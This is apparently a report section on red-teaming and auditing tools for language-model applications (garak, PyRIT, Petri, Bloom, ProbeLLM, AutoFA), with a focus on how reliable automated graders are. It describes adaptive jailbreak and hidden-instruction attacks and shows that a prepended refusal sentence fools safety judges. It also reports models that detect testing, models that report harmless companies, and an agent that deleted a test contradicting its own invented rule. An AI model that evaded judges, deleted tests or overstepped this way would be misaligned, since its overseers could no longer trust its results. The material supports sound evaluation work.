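Two broader frameworks, Inspect and Promptfoo, cover many other kinds of testing. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) publishes Inspect, which evaluates models and agents. Inspect can also search saved logs from many evaluations at once, for example to find signs that a model recognised it was being tested. Promptfoo combines ordinary quality tests with attacks and can run them automatically each time a developer changes the application's code. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) reports that Promptfoo is now part of OpenAI, but its code is still open source.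 A company that uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with a competitor's may want to repeat a few of the tests with another tool.

### Static and adaptive probes

A static probe sends inputs fixed before the run, while an adaptive probe bases each new input on the model's earlier replies. garak has both kinds, and PyRIT's loop is adaptive.

| | Static probe | Adaptive probe |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The inputs stay the same, though the replies may vary | The attacking model may take a different route each time |
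| Cost | One call to the system for each reply, plus grading | Calls to the attacking model, the system and usually a grading model at every turn |
| Depth | Cannot pursue a promising reply | Can build on a partial success over several turns |
| Ageing | Fast, once developers train models on the published prompts | Slower, but the attacking model also falls behind |

Multi-turn attacks can require many more model calls than static prompts. Testing 100 objectives with one static prompt each and five replies per prompt takes 500 calls to the assistant, and a keyword detector grades the replies with very little computation. A PyRIT conversation can take up to ten turns with three model calls in each, so 100 objectives could need 3,000 calls. Repeating every conversation five times would raise the maximum to 15,000, although many conversations would end early because the attack succeeded.

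Static probes become less useful over time because their prompts are public. Derczynski and colleagues call this decline "dataset rot". Model developers fix the problems that a set of prompts reveals, and the prompts may also end up in training data. Scores then rise while fewer of the prompts represent what real attackers do.

One adaptive probe for toxic language uses a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, fine-tuned on what human testers wrote in conversations where a chatbot eventually said something toxic. This attacking model held 20 dialogues with each of seven models, with five exchanges per dialogue. It could see only the latest reply, but it got toxic text from every model. The share of toxic replies ranged from 1.0% for GPT-3.5 to 26.7% for OPT 6.7B, an open model.

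These models are long out of date, and the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 (2.9%) could easily be chance with so few dialogues. But the experiment shows that even a crude adaptive attack can work. The training conversations have also aged, because developers had used the same collection to make models safer. garak can retrain the attacking model on successful attacks from a user's own scans, which should slow this ageing.

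The airline could sensibly run static probes after every change and adaptive ones before a major release. When an adaptive attack succeeds, the tester can save the conversation as a static test. But a long conversation may not replay well. If the changed assistant responds differently to the second message, the attacker's recorded third message will no longer make sense. In that case it is better to save the attack's objective and let the attacking model try again.

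### Scans as regression tests

In software engineering, a regression is a new fault in something that used to work, and developers rerun regression tests after each change to catch such faults. The airline might switch to a cheaper model, or add a line to the assistant's instructions telling it to be more generous to families. Either change could make the assistant promise refunds that it used to refuse. Running the same scan before and after the change would help the airline detect this.

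Two scans can be compared fairly only if everything but the assistant stays the same. garak's developers say that no garak score is stable over time and that a newer version will most likely give the same system a worse score. These tools change often. garak, for example, went from version 0.17.1 in mid-October 2026 to 0.18.0 by early December. The program that calculates garak's overall score also prints a checksum, a short code that depends on how the scan was set up. If two scans have different checksums, their scores aren't comparable.

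An airline needs to update garak to catch new attacks, but it should update the scanner and the assistant at different times. If it must update both at once, it can keep a copy of the old assistant and run the new scanner on both versions. The provider may also change the model without telling anyone. Derczynski and colleagues note that companies sometimes update live models from day to day, so a weekly scan is worthwhile even if the airline's developers have changed nothing.

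Total scores can hide a regression. An update might fix failures on 20 prompts and cause failures on 20 others, leaving the failure rate the same. The tester should compare results prompt by prompt. If a prompt passed before and fails now, the tester should send it many more times to each version to see whether the change is real.

CyberScoop reports that Rampart, a separate Microsoft tool released in May 2026, uses PyRIT to test agents while developers are still building them. It focuses on hidden instructions in material that an agent retrieves and includes harmless cases as well as attacks. The harmless cases would help the airline notice if an update that makes the assistant ignore hidden instructions also makes it ignore a partner hotel's real refund terms. Giskard's *2.0.0 (2025-09-25)* (2025) gave the company's commercial product a way to turn successful attacks into tests that a developer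 can rerun.

### Sending hits back to AVID

A hit can also help other developers if the tester reports it to a catalogue such as AVID. To do this with garak, the tester runs it a second time, on the saved log instead of a model, to convert the results into AVID's format, and then submits the file through AVID's reporting form (Derczynski, Anderson and Majumdar, *AVID Announces Integration with garak, a Vulnerability Scanner for LLMs*). AVID's founders also worked with Giskard. Version 2 could export its findings in the same format, with AVID categories already attached (Dora and Majumdar, *AVID Announces Integration with Giskard Scan*).

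Converting garak's hits into a report saves typing but doesn't check whether the hits are real. A person should read a sample of them first, because a detector with an outdated package list could produce dozens of false findings. The report should also give the garak version, the model version and the settings.

The airline may not want to publish an attack that works on its assistant. It could instead repeat the probe on the underlying model, without the airline's instructions and documents, and submit that result if the failure still appears. That result would also be more useful to other companies, which can rent the same model but can't test the airline's assistant.

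### Where scans go wrong

Some prompts never reach the model being tested. Derczynski and colleagues couldn't get full results for Cohere's models because the company's service rejected the toxic messages that the attacking model wrote. garak's totals exclude replies that it can't score, which is reasonable but can leave a lot of uncertainty.

Suppose the airline requests 3,000 replies, a filter rejects 1,000 of the prompts, and the detector finds 90 failures in the remaining 2,000 replies. The reported failure rate is 4.5%. The model's true rate across all 3,000 prompts is 3% if it would have handled every rejected prompt safely, and about 36% if it would have failed on all of them. The airline can count the rejections as successes only if its live assistant uses the same filter.

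Rate limits cause similar trouble. Model providers restrict how many requests a customer can send per minute, and a scan can easily exceed the limit. A badly written test might save the resulting error message as a reply and record a pass because the message contains nothing harmful. According to Microsoft's documentation, Rampart avoids this by counting passes, failures, undetermined results and technical errors separately. With any other tool, the tester should check how many real replies a score is based on.

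A scan can also do damage. Derczynski and colleagues warn that garak can affect live systems and that testers need permission to use it. The airline should scan a copy of the assistant in which the refund tool moves no money.

Errors are hardest to notice when a probe doesn't fit the application. The airline's assistant doesn't write software. If the package probe asks it for Python code and the assistant declines, the detector finds no invented packages and records a perfect score. That score doesn't measure how the assistant handles refunds, and averaging it with the others makes the assistant look safer. A poorly matched probe can also make an assistant look less safe, for example by marking down a security company's assistant for discussing malware.

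garak has an experimental feature for this, which was still incomplete in July 2026. garak's *Context-Aware Scanning (CAS)* describes how a tester can state which behaviours an application should allow. garak also separates an attack's technique, such as role play, from the behaviour that it tries to produce, so a tester can try one technique on many behaviours. And it aims to check first whether the model will produce the behaviour on a plain request. If the airline's assistant promises an excluded refund to anyone who asks politely, an elaborate attack that gets the same promise hasn't found a new weakness.

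## Deciding whether a response counts as a failure

Once the airline's assistant has answered the 600 refund prompts, a grader has to mark each reply as acceptable or not. According to garak's *Understanding detectors*, the scanner's probes often produce tens of thousands of replies, so software has to do most of the grading. The reported failure rate therefore depends on the grader's mistakes as well as the assistant's.

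### Four kinds of grader

The simplest graders search each reply for a phrase such as "I can't help" and mark the reply by whether it appears. This method needs very little computation and always gives the same result for the same text, but it ignores context. *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners* (Brokman, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) describes a grader that treated the word "unethical" as a sign of refusal, and so passed a reply stating that the model was willing to produce unethical content. Another grader missed a successful attack because it searched for a label followed by a colon, and the model had left out the colon.

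A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to recognise one kind of content, such as instructions for violence. It can catch harmful replies that contain none of the expected words, but it may be unreliable on text unlike its training examples. A classifier for violent content would not detect invented baggage fees.

A model judge is a general-purpose language model that reads the reply along with written grading instructions. The airline could give it the refund policy and ask whether every rule in the reply appears there. The judge can misread its instructions, though. Brokman and colleagues describe one that identified harmful advice in a reply but passed it because the reply also contained a refusal. In another case, Giskard generated a requirement that the assistant offer users a way to report problems. Its judge then failed a model that had correctly refused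 to help with hacking, because the refusal didn't mention a way to report problems.

Human reviewers usually understand context best, but they are slow and expensive, and they make mistakes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, had two people label 80 harmful replies that had harmless text added around them. The reviewers disagreed on five, and in two of those cases a polite refusal at the start had misled one of them.

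Some failures can be detected without interpreting the model's reply. For example, a program can catch a double refund by counting the payments in the refund tool's log.

### The first comparison of scanners

The attack success rate is an average of the grader's verdicts. For *N* prompts, with *yᵢ* as the reply to prompt *xᵢ*, it is:

ASR = (1/*N*) × Σ *g*(*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*)

Here *g* is 1 if the grader calls the reply a failure and 0 if it doesn't. A new grader can change the rate even if every prompt and reply stays the same.

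Brokman and colleagues, who work at Fujitsu, made what they believe was the first hands-on comparison of scanners. They ran garak, Giskard, PyRIT and CyberSecEval (a Meta tool that concentrates on code) against Llama 3 8B, Command R, GPT-4o and Mistral Small. The four scanners sent about 5,000 different prompts. The researchers then labelled 1,045 attacks and replies by hand and used the labels to estimate each scanner's margin of error. The table shows the results for jailbreaks on GPT-4o.

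| Scanner | Prompts | Reported success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| garak | 802 | 55.0% | 16.8 points |
| CyberSecEval | 251 | 48.6% | 14.3 points |
| PyRIT | 310 | 9.0% | 8.9 points |
| Giskard | 90 | 7.8% | 3.1 points |

A company that tested GPT-4o only with garak would have thought it far easier to attack than a company that used only Giskard would have. Across all the tests, the most reliable graders were those in PyRIT and Giskard, which mostly use models as judges. In the worst case, garak's graders misjudged 37% of the attacks.

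The true error rates were probably higher, because Brokman and colleagues left out ambiguous replies. The versions they tested date from 2024, so the figures don't describe the current tools. The comparison also can't show how much of the difference between scanners came from the graders, since each scanner used its own prompts.

### Two graders on the same replies

Two of the same researchers helped design a later experiment that isolates the grader's effect. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) ran 25 of garak's attack categories against Mistral Small, Command A and GPT-5-mini. They scanned each model three times, with up to 100 prompts per category. They then graded each of the roughly 23,000 replies with both garak's default grader for that category and a model judge, Grok-4.1, that had general instructions for recognising a successful attack. Most of garak's built-in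 graders (82%) used fixed rules such as word matching.

The two graders disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and in six of those they disagreed on more than half. In one category, where the prompts are designed to get a model to support false claims, they disagreed on 97%.

Disagreement between graders doesn't show which one is right. Labelling 23,000 replies by hand would have been expensive, so Erez and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.2, as a verifier for the 22 categories. They gave it the goal of the attack, the prompt and the reply, but not the earlier verdicts. Averaged over the categories, the default graders agreed with the verifier 72% of the time, and the model judge agreed with it 89% of the time.

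| Attack category | Default grader's agreement with verifier | Model judge's agreement with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Support for false claims | 2.0% | 93.7% |
| Malware | 20.7% | 95.3% |
| Instructions hidden in a document | 89.3% | 91.3% |
| Invented software packages | 90.3% | 96.3% |
| Memorised training text | 88.0% | 79.0% |
| Automated jailbreak search | 82.1% | 74.6% |
| Controversial topics | 51.2% | 59.5% |

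Three very poor default graders, including those for false claims and malware, account for about 60% of the difference between the two averages. The default graders did better in four categories, though by only 0.3 percentage points in one of them.

Erez and colleagues conclude that a reported success rate can be off by up to 33 points in either direction, depending on the grader. They calculate this margin as the share of replies on which the model judge and the verifier disagree. It is an upper limit on the difference between the two graders' rates, because some disagreements cancel out. If the judge wrongly flags ten replies and wrongly passes ten others, its success rate is still correct. (The 59.5% agreement on controversial topics would give an even wider margin, about 40 points.)

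### Who checks the verifier?

These results depend on the verifier, which is a model judge. Erez and colleagues compared its labels with human labels on 200 replies and found 93% agreement. The verifier labelled ten replies as successful attacks that the human didn't, and the human labelled four that the verifier didn't. The only human labeller was the paper's first author. The sample averaged eight replies per category, too few to show whether the verifier was reliable in any one of them.

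The main finding probably holds despite this weakness. Even if the verifier was wrong on 7% of all replies and every error favoured the model judge, the judge's true accuracy would still be slightly higher than the default graders', at about 82% compared with about 79%.

The results for individual categories are less certain. For example, the verifier had no list of real software packages, while garak's default grader checks each name against one. When the two disagreed about whether a package existed, the default grader may well have been right. Two language models may also share mistakes that a word list wouldn't make, which would raise their agreement without making either more accurate.

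### How model judges go wrong

Gao tested four graders on 596replies that people had already labelled. One was a classifier trained to recognise harmful replies, and the other three were small open models used as judges. People had labelled about 45% of the replies harmful. The last column below, calculated from Gao's other figures, shows the attack success rate that would result from using each grader.

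| Grader | Flags that were correct (precision) | Harmful replies caught (recall) | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The classifier flagged too many replies as harmful, while the judges missed many harmful ones. A developer who used the smallest judge might have concluded that the attacks rarely worked.

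Gao then added harmless text around replies that each grader had correctly flagged, without changing the harmful part. At least one such addition reversed the verdict in 57% to 100% of cases, depending on the judge. Adding a single sentence of refusal at the start was enough in 39% to 88% of cases. The classifier's verdict changed in only 3.4% of cases, but a stronger attack that used its published weights reversed its verdict on 21 of 30 replies.

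Larger judges may be much harder to fool, and Gao didn't try to improve the judges' instructions. But the refusal result matters for regression tests. If an update makes the airline's assistant open every reply with an apology, a weak judge might report fewer invented refund rules even if the assistant invents just as many.

The worst results for safety judges come from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared the verdicts of four open judges with 6,642 human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. Averaging their scores didn't solve the problem, because on some kinds of request nearly all of them agreed on the wrong answer.

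The researchers labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, and people considered only 1,437 of those harmful. This selection left out the plain refusals that are easy to grade, so the result doesn't mean that a judge misgrades half the replies in an ordinary scan. The judges were also older models, but the experiment is still a good reason to have a person read the flagged replies.

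Repeated attempts make false alarms more serious. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of acceptable replies, its errors are independent, and a tool sends each prompt five times, about 23% of the prompts will have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵). A measure such as garak's hit@5 would count these prompts as successful attacks even if the assistant never failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that an attack that generates many replies and keeps the one most likely to be harmful looked like the best method on one model, but came last after a correction for false alarms.

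A judge may also favour models from its own provider. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) found that GPT-5.5 ranked second for safety on open-ended questions when it graded itself, but near the bottom when other companies' models graded it. The sample was too small to confirm the effect for GPT-5.5 alone, but the judges as a group showed a similar pattern. The judges were also more lenient than clinicians. An airline whose assistant runs on one company's model should probably choose a judge from another company.

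How well a model judges a response also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated areas such as finance, and better at spotting explicit content such as violence. Invented refund rules are closer to financial advice than to violence, since a false rule can sound reasonable. Model judges also have trouble with long records of an agent's actions. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), they agreed well with people about which files a coding agent had read, but struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions from start to finish.

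### Rare failures and false alarms

Even a good grader can greatly overstate the rate of a rare failure. How much it does so depends on its sensitivity (also called recall), which is the share of true failures it flags, and its specificity, which is the share of acceptable replies it passes.

Suppose the airline collects 1,000 replies, of which 20 contain an invented refund rule. The grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%.

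| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failures | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Acceptable replies | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The grader flags 67 of the 1,000 responses as failures, a rate of 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of 2%. Only 18 of those flags, or 27%, are correct. The other 49 are false alarms, and they outnumber the correct flags because only 20 of the 1,000 responses are failures, which leaves 980 that the grader could flag by mistake.

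If the airline knows the grader's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct the rate. With a true failure rate of *θ*, the grader should on average report:

observed rate = sensitivity × *θ* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *θ*)

The first term is the share of replies that the grader flags correctly, and the second is the share that it flags by mistake. Solving for *θ* gives:

*θ* = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

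For the airline, this is (0.067 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, the true rate. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits it to a 1978 paper. The estimator comes from medical screening, where a test for a rare disease has the same problem. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges and adds a method for calculating the remaining uncertainty.

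Gao and *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the grader's precision. At the airline, that gives 6.7% × 27% = 1.8%, which is close to the true rate but leaves out the two failures the grader missed. The precision also needs to be measured on replies with the same mix of good and bad as those being graded. On a test set with equal numbers of each, this grader's precision would be about 95%, and the corrected rate would still be 6.3%.

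Summary scores for graders can hide the same problem. garak's *Detector Quality Metrics* describes how the scanner's developers now test detectors on labelled replies. They rank each detector by its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and call anything above 0.8 "excellent". A sample results file shows a detector with an F1 of 0.85, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 75%. These numbers only illustrate the file format, but a detector like this would report a failure rate of about 26% when the true rate was 2%. Some of the labels used to calculate garak's detector scores come from language models instead of people.

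### When the correction fails

The formula becomes unreliable when the grader is little better than guessing. A grader that flags 30% of failures and 30% of acceptable replies has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7, which makes the denominator zero, so the formula gives no answer. The closer the denominator is to zero, the more small errors in the other numbers change the result.

When failures are rare, correcting the measured failure rate requires an accurate estimate of the grader's specificity, even if the grader is good. If the airline estimated specificity at 97% from its labelled sample when the true value was 95%, the corrected failure rate would be 4.3%. An estimate of 93% would give −0.4%, which is impossible. An estimate based on 100 acceptable replies can easily be off by two points.

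This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used the correction on tests of whether models recommend products that don't exist. For one catalogue, specificity was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

Comparisons between two systems can go wrong even with plenty of labels, because a grader may make different mistakes on each. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which attacks succeed half the time on both systems and the grader is right 80% of the time on both. But the grader reports attack success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other. This can happen if it catches 76% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable replies, but catches 90% of the second system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of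 its acceptable replies.

Using one set of judge error rates to correct two models' scores can make the comparison less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. That judge was barely better than chance on Gemma's answers. After a correction that used the same error rates for both models, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, and the range of plausible values didn't include zero.

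Fiedler got better results from a method called PPI++, which starts with the rate in a human-labelled sample of each model's answers. It then adjusts that rate according to how the judge's verdicts on the full test differ from its verdicts on the sample. The adjustment shrinks as the judge gets worse, so a poor judge distorts the result less. On the biology questions, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 15 points instead of 4.8. Fiedler advises making weaker claims when the judge is this poor.

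The assumption that error rates carry over is easy to overlook. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers. Its labelled sample contained no pairs in which people had written both comments, so the researchers had to assume that the judge was equally accurate on those, which they call plausible but untested. An airline would make a similar assumption if it measured a grader's error rates on questions about missed connections and applied them to questions about bereavement fares.

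### Labelling replies and replacing graders

The airline needs a labelled sample for each failure mode, because a grader that works well for one may be useless for another. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) shows that a basic check of a grader can be fairly small. Two people labelled 100 answers from five models, and each agreed with the model judge on 95% or 96% of them, nearly as often as they agreed with each other (97%).

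The people who label the replies shouldn't see the grader's verdict first. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which may have pushed the labels towards it. The airline should also count missing verdicts separately. The judge in *RAG-Safety-Bench* returned no verdict on 5% of 6,920 answers, and the researchers counted these as "false". In *UDHRBench* (2026), a test of how models treat human rights, one judge's safety filter was especially likely to refuse to grade the bad replies. If the airline counted such refusals as passes, its assistant would look safer than it is.

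A random sample isn't enough for a rare failure, because 100 replies would contain only about two invented refund rules. Reading every reply that the grader flags is more efficient. In the earlier example, the grader flagged 67 replies, 18 of which were real failures. Reading all 67 would take a little over an hour at one minute each.

The two missed failures are harder to find among the 933 replies that passed. The airline could instead estimate how often the grader misses a failure by having a tester insert false rules into 100 correct replies and count how many the grader catches. This estimate may be too low, since the tester's made-up rules may be easier to spot than the assistant's own mistakes.

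Better software graders are cheap by comparison. Erez and colleagues ran a basic garak scan for about $15, most of which paid for the tested model's replies. They replaced the default graders with Grok-4.1 one category at a time, starting with the category where it helped most.

| Graders replaced | Extra cost per scan | Average agreement with verifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 72% |
| The first few | $0.15 | 81.9% |
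| A larger group | $1.66 | 88.6% |
| All | $5.25 | 89.3% |

Agreement was highest, at 89.9%, after 17 of the default graders were replaced. Replacing the rest lowered agreement slightly, because the default graders were better in some categories. These costs don't include the verifier. To find out which graders to replace, a developer would need to run the verifier at least once or have enough human labels.

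The hidden-instructions category accounted for nearly half of the text Grok-4.1 had to process, because its prompts are long. The model judge improved agreement in that category by only two points. An airline could keep the default grader for hidden instructions and use a model judge for invented refund rules.

If the airline later switches to a different judge, it can test the new one on the replies it has already labelled, without more human work. It does need fresh labels for a new version of the assistant, because the judge may make different mistakes on that version's replies.

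## Searching for failures that no catalogue lists

The airline's tests all start from a failure somebody already knew about. An employee wrote the 600 refund prompts because chatbots are known to invent refund rules, and garak has probes for hidden instructions because researchers had seen models follow them. Even a perfect grader can't catch a failure that none of the prompts trigger.

### Known and unknown risks

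*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and sorts them by whether people are aware of the risk each one tests for and whether they understand it. A risk is understood if documented evidence shows how the failure happens. The airline examples in the table are illustrations.

| Kind of risk | Meaning | At the airline | Benchmarks |
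|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented failures that testers look for | Invented refund rules | 170 (81%) |
| Known unknowns | Risks that testers expect but don't fully understand | A new way to trick the refund tool | 33 (16%) |
| Unknown knowns | Problems documented elsewhere that safety testers overlook | Worse answers during a strike, when customers ask unusual questions | 5 (2%) |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody foresaw | The airline could only name one afterwards | 2 (1%) |

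The last row lists two benchmarks. For one, a language model wrote the test questions, and the results revealed unexpected behaviour such as sycophancy. In the other, LLMArena, several models interacted.

A risk moves up the table once people find and study it. Sycophancy is now a known known, although OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update without a test for it.

To find the benchmarks, Yu and colleagues searched conference papers and preprints for safety-related keywords, then read and classified the results in batches. They stopped finding new patterns after about 160 benchmarks but continued to 210 to make sure. Because the search required the word "benchmark", it probably missed some red-teaming studies and auditing tools, so researchers may do more exploring than the table shows. But the difference between 170 and 2 is probably too large for these omissions to explain fully.

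Of the 210 benchmarks, 89% use fixed data and 68% test a model with a single message. Such tests could easily miss a double refund, which takes several steps and a badly timed lookup.

Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark developers state which risks they leave out, something only 34% did. They also want developers to treat familiar machine-learning problems, such as a model doing worse on inputs unlike its training data, as safety risks. To find new failures, they suggest programs that turn simple prompts into harder variants, tests in which several models interact, and websites where outsiders can submit failures and get credit for them.

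### Searching with ProbeLLM

An automated search for new failures usually follows the same loop:

1. A model proposes an input.
2. The system under test responds.
3. A checker decides whether the response is a failure.
4. The program uses the result to choose what to try next.
5. After many rounds, it groups the failures and gives each group a name.

PyRIT's attacks also build on earlier replies, but the tester chooses in advance which failure to look for. *PROBELLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that starts from ordinary test questions and looks for any kind of wrong answer.

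The program, ProbeLLM, starts with questions from an existing benchmark that the model gets wrong. It then makes two kinds of move. To find new subjects, a "macro" move groups the questions tried so far, picks a typical one from each group, and prompts a question-writing model for a question on a different topic. A "micro" move changes a detail in one earlier question, such as a name or a number. At the airline, a macro move might go from refunds to travelling with pets, and a micro move might change a cat to a parrot.

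The question-writing model, usually GPT-5.2, can search the web and run Python code to work out the correct answer. GPT-5.2 also compares the tested model's answer with that reference answer.

ProbeLLM arranges its questions in a tree, in which each new question branches off an earlier one. To decide which branch to follow, it gives each a score:

score = *E*/*N* + *β* × √(ln *P* / *N*)

*N* is the number of questions the program has already generated from that branch, and *E* is how many of them the model got wrong. *P* is the same count for the parent question, and *β* sets how much the program favours branches it has hardly tried. Suppose *P* is 20 and *β* is 0.5. One branch has produced 6 failures from 10 questions, so it scores 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87. Another has produced 1 failure from 2 questions, so it scores 0.50 + 0.61 = 1.11. The program follows the second branch, although its failure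 rate is lower, because two questions are too few to judge it by. Programs that play board games use the same method, called Monte Carlo tree search, to choose which moves to examine.

### From failures to failure modes

A list of several hundred wrong answers isn't much use until somebody works out what they have in common. Software can group similar texts by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. But embedding only the questions would mostly group them by subject. All the chemistry questions might end up together, even if the model misread some and made arithmetic mistakes in others.

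Huang and colleagues therefore have GPT-5.2 describe how each answer differs from the correct one, and they embed the question and this description together. A clustering program then looks for dense groups and leaves out isolated failures.

A language model names each group using a few typical failures from the group's centre and others from its edge. Each edge failure is paired with the most similar question that the tested model got right. These pairs help prevent names that are too broad. For example, the airline's assistant might invent a deadline for claims after a theft but correctly quote the one for claims after an illness. The name "wrong about deadlines" would then be too broad, because the problem might be that the assistant invents a deadline when the policy doesn't give one.

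One group of failures that ProbeLLM found concerns database design. When asked to design a library database without duplicated information, the model created a separate table for authors but also left the author's name in the table of books. The group's description is specific enough that a tester could look for the same mistake in a shop's database.

### Results on 12 models

Huang and colleagues tested 12 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. They started from five public benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, language understanding, programming, common sense and popular misconceptions. They allowed 100 search steps per benchmark. The models got 31% to 90% of the generated questions wrong, depending on the model and the benchmark. Each question cost less than $0.10.

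For four of the models, the researchers compared the groups of failures from ProbeLLM with groups from the fixed benchmarks.

| Model | Groups from benchmarks | Average size | Groups from ProbeLLM | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4 | 30.3 | 10 | 10.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 60.3 | 19 | 12.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 114.0 | 11 | 13.6 |
| Ministral 14B | 6 | 25.0 | 18 | 10.6 |

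For Llama, both methods sorted about 240 failures into groups. ProbeLLM produced 19 specific groups, which are more useful to a developer than the other method's four vague ones. When the researchers mixed equal numbers of failures from the two sources and regrouped them, few groups contained failures from both.

ProbeLLM also did better than two earlier automated methods. On questions derived from the general-knowledge benchmark, it made Llama fail 86% of the time, compared with 67% for AutoDetect and 46% for PAIR. As Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison is a little unfair to PAIR because its developers built it for jailbreaks.

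Five people checked samples of the reference answers and automatic verdicts, and accepted about 94% of the answers and all of the verdicts. The rejected answers matter more for a strong model because it fails less often. In a separate comparison of OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 failed 29% of its questions. If 6% of all those questions had a wrong reference answer and GPT-5.2 answered them correctly, more than a fifth of its recorded failures would be mistakes in the test.

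Searches of this kind now cover agents too. *ProbeAgent* (2026) examined 22 agent configurations on 10 benchmarks and turned 1,244 explained failures into 536 descriptions of failure modes. That is an average of about 2.3 failures per description, so many of the descriptions may rest on very little evidence.

### Audits with Petri and Bloom

ProbeLLM needs questions with a right answer, so in its current form it can't look for behaviour such as flattery or deception. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, was built to look for such behaviour. The user writes a "seed instruction", a short description of a situation to explore. The airline might write, "Play a customer with a weak claim and a sad story, and see whether the assistant bends the policy."

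An auditing model plans a scenario, writes instructions for the model under test and gives it imaginary tools. The auditing model plays the user and makes up the tools' outputs. If a conversation is unproductive, it can go back to an earlier message and try something else. A judge model scores the finished transcript on many kinds of behaviour, including deception and sycophancy, so that people can read the most worrying conversations first.

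Anthropic's first published run used 111 seed instructions on 14 leading models. In some scenarios, the model worked for a fictional company and discovered apparent wrongdoing. Some models tried to report the company even when its actions were harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or releasing clean water into the sea. Anthropic suggested that the models might be following a familiar story about whistleblowers without weighing the harm. The discovery was useful, but it depended on the researchers thinking to test harmless cases.

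Bloom, which Anthropic released in December 2025, takes a description of one behaviour and measures how often and how strongly it appears. One model works out what the behaviour would look like and invents scenarios that might produce it. Bloom then runs the scenarios, and a judge scores the results. Anthropic published results for four behaviours on 16 models. An airline could use Petri to discover that its assistant gives in to customers who tell sad stories, then use Bloom to compare how often two versions of the assistant give in.

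A second version of Petri, from January 2026, added more scenarios. It also added a filter to remove unrealistic ones, because models sometimes detect that they are being tested.

### Reading transcripts with AutoFA

AutoFA, an open-source tool that NVIDIA released in November 2026, starts from tests that a model has already failed. According to Park's (2026) Korean summary of the release, the tool first gives each failure a cause from a fixed taxonomy. A coding agent then reads the transcripts, looks for recurring patterns that the taxonomy lacks, and writes a small Python program to detect each one.

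The second step is useful because the fixed categories can be very broad. According to Barlark's *AutoFA Asks Why Models Fail. Several Answers Involve Studying for the Test* (2026), an AI-written article about the release, one category ("observation failure") covered 89% of the failures on the visual benchmark BabyVision. From that label, a developer can learn that the model misread the pictures, but not why. AutoFA added 13 categories to the taxonomy.

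One new failure mode appeared on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts in scientific papers. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was asked which line always stays above the others. It correctly worked out that none did, but then reasoned that benchmark questions usually expect a line, and answered with the yellow one in all three attempts. This habit of supplying an expected answer explained 21% of the failures on CharXiv and 26% on BabyVision. NVIDIA suspects that the training data rarely included "none" as a correct answer. Training on more chart questions of the same kind would probably not help, but training on questions with no answer might. An airline's assistant with this habit might invent a refund deadline because customers usually expect one.

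The second example is more debatable. A coding agent had to let users of a small programming language replace one character in a text. The language already accepted −1 to read the last character, but the task didn't say whether −1 should also work for replacing it. The agent saw that the language rejected negative positions when changing lists, so it applied the same rule to text. It wrote a test that contradicted the rule, decided that the test was wrong and deleted it. The agent then failed a hidden test of the same behaviour. NVIDIA blames the agent for inventing a rule. The agent had some support for its choice, and a clearer task would have prevented the problem, but deleting the test is harder to defend.

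AutoFA also finds faults in benchmarks. Barlark reports that 11% of the CharXiv failures came from incorrect reference answers and 8% of failures across four visual benchmarks came from faulty tasks or graders. On a programming benchmark, Park counted 62 failures in which, according to AutoFA's judge, the grader had rejected a correct answer. These failures came from only ten problems, so a person could check them all fairly quickly.

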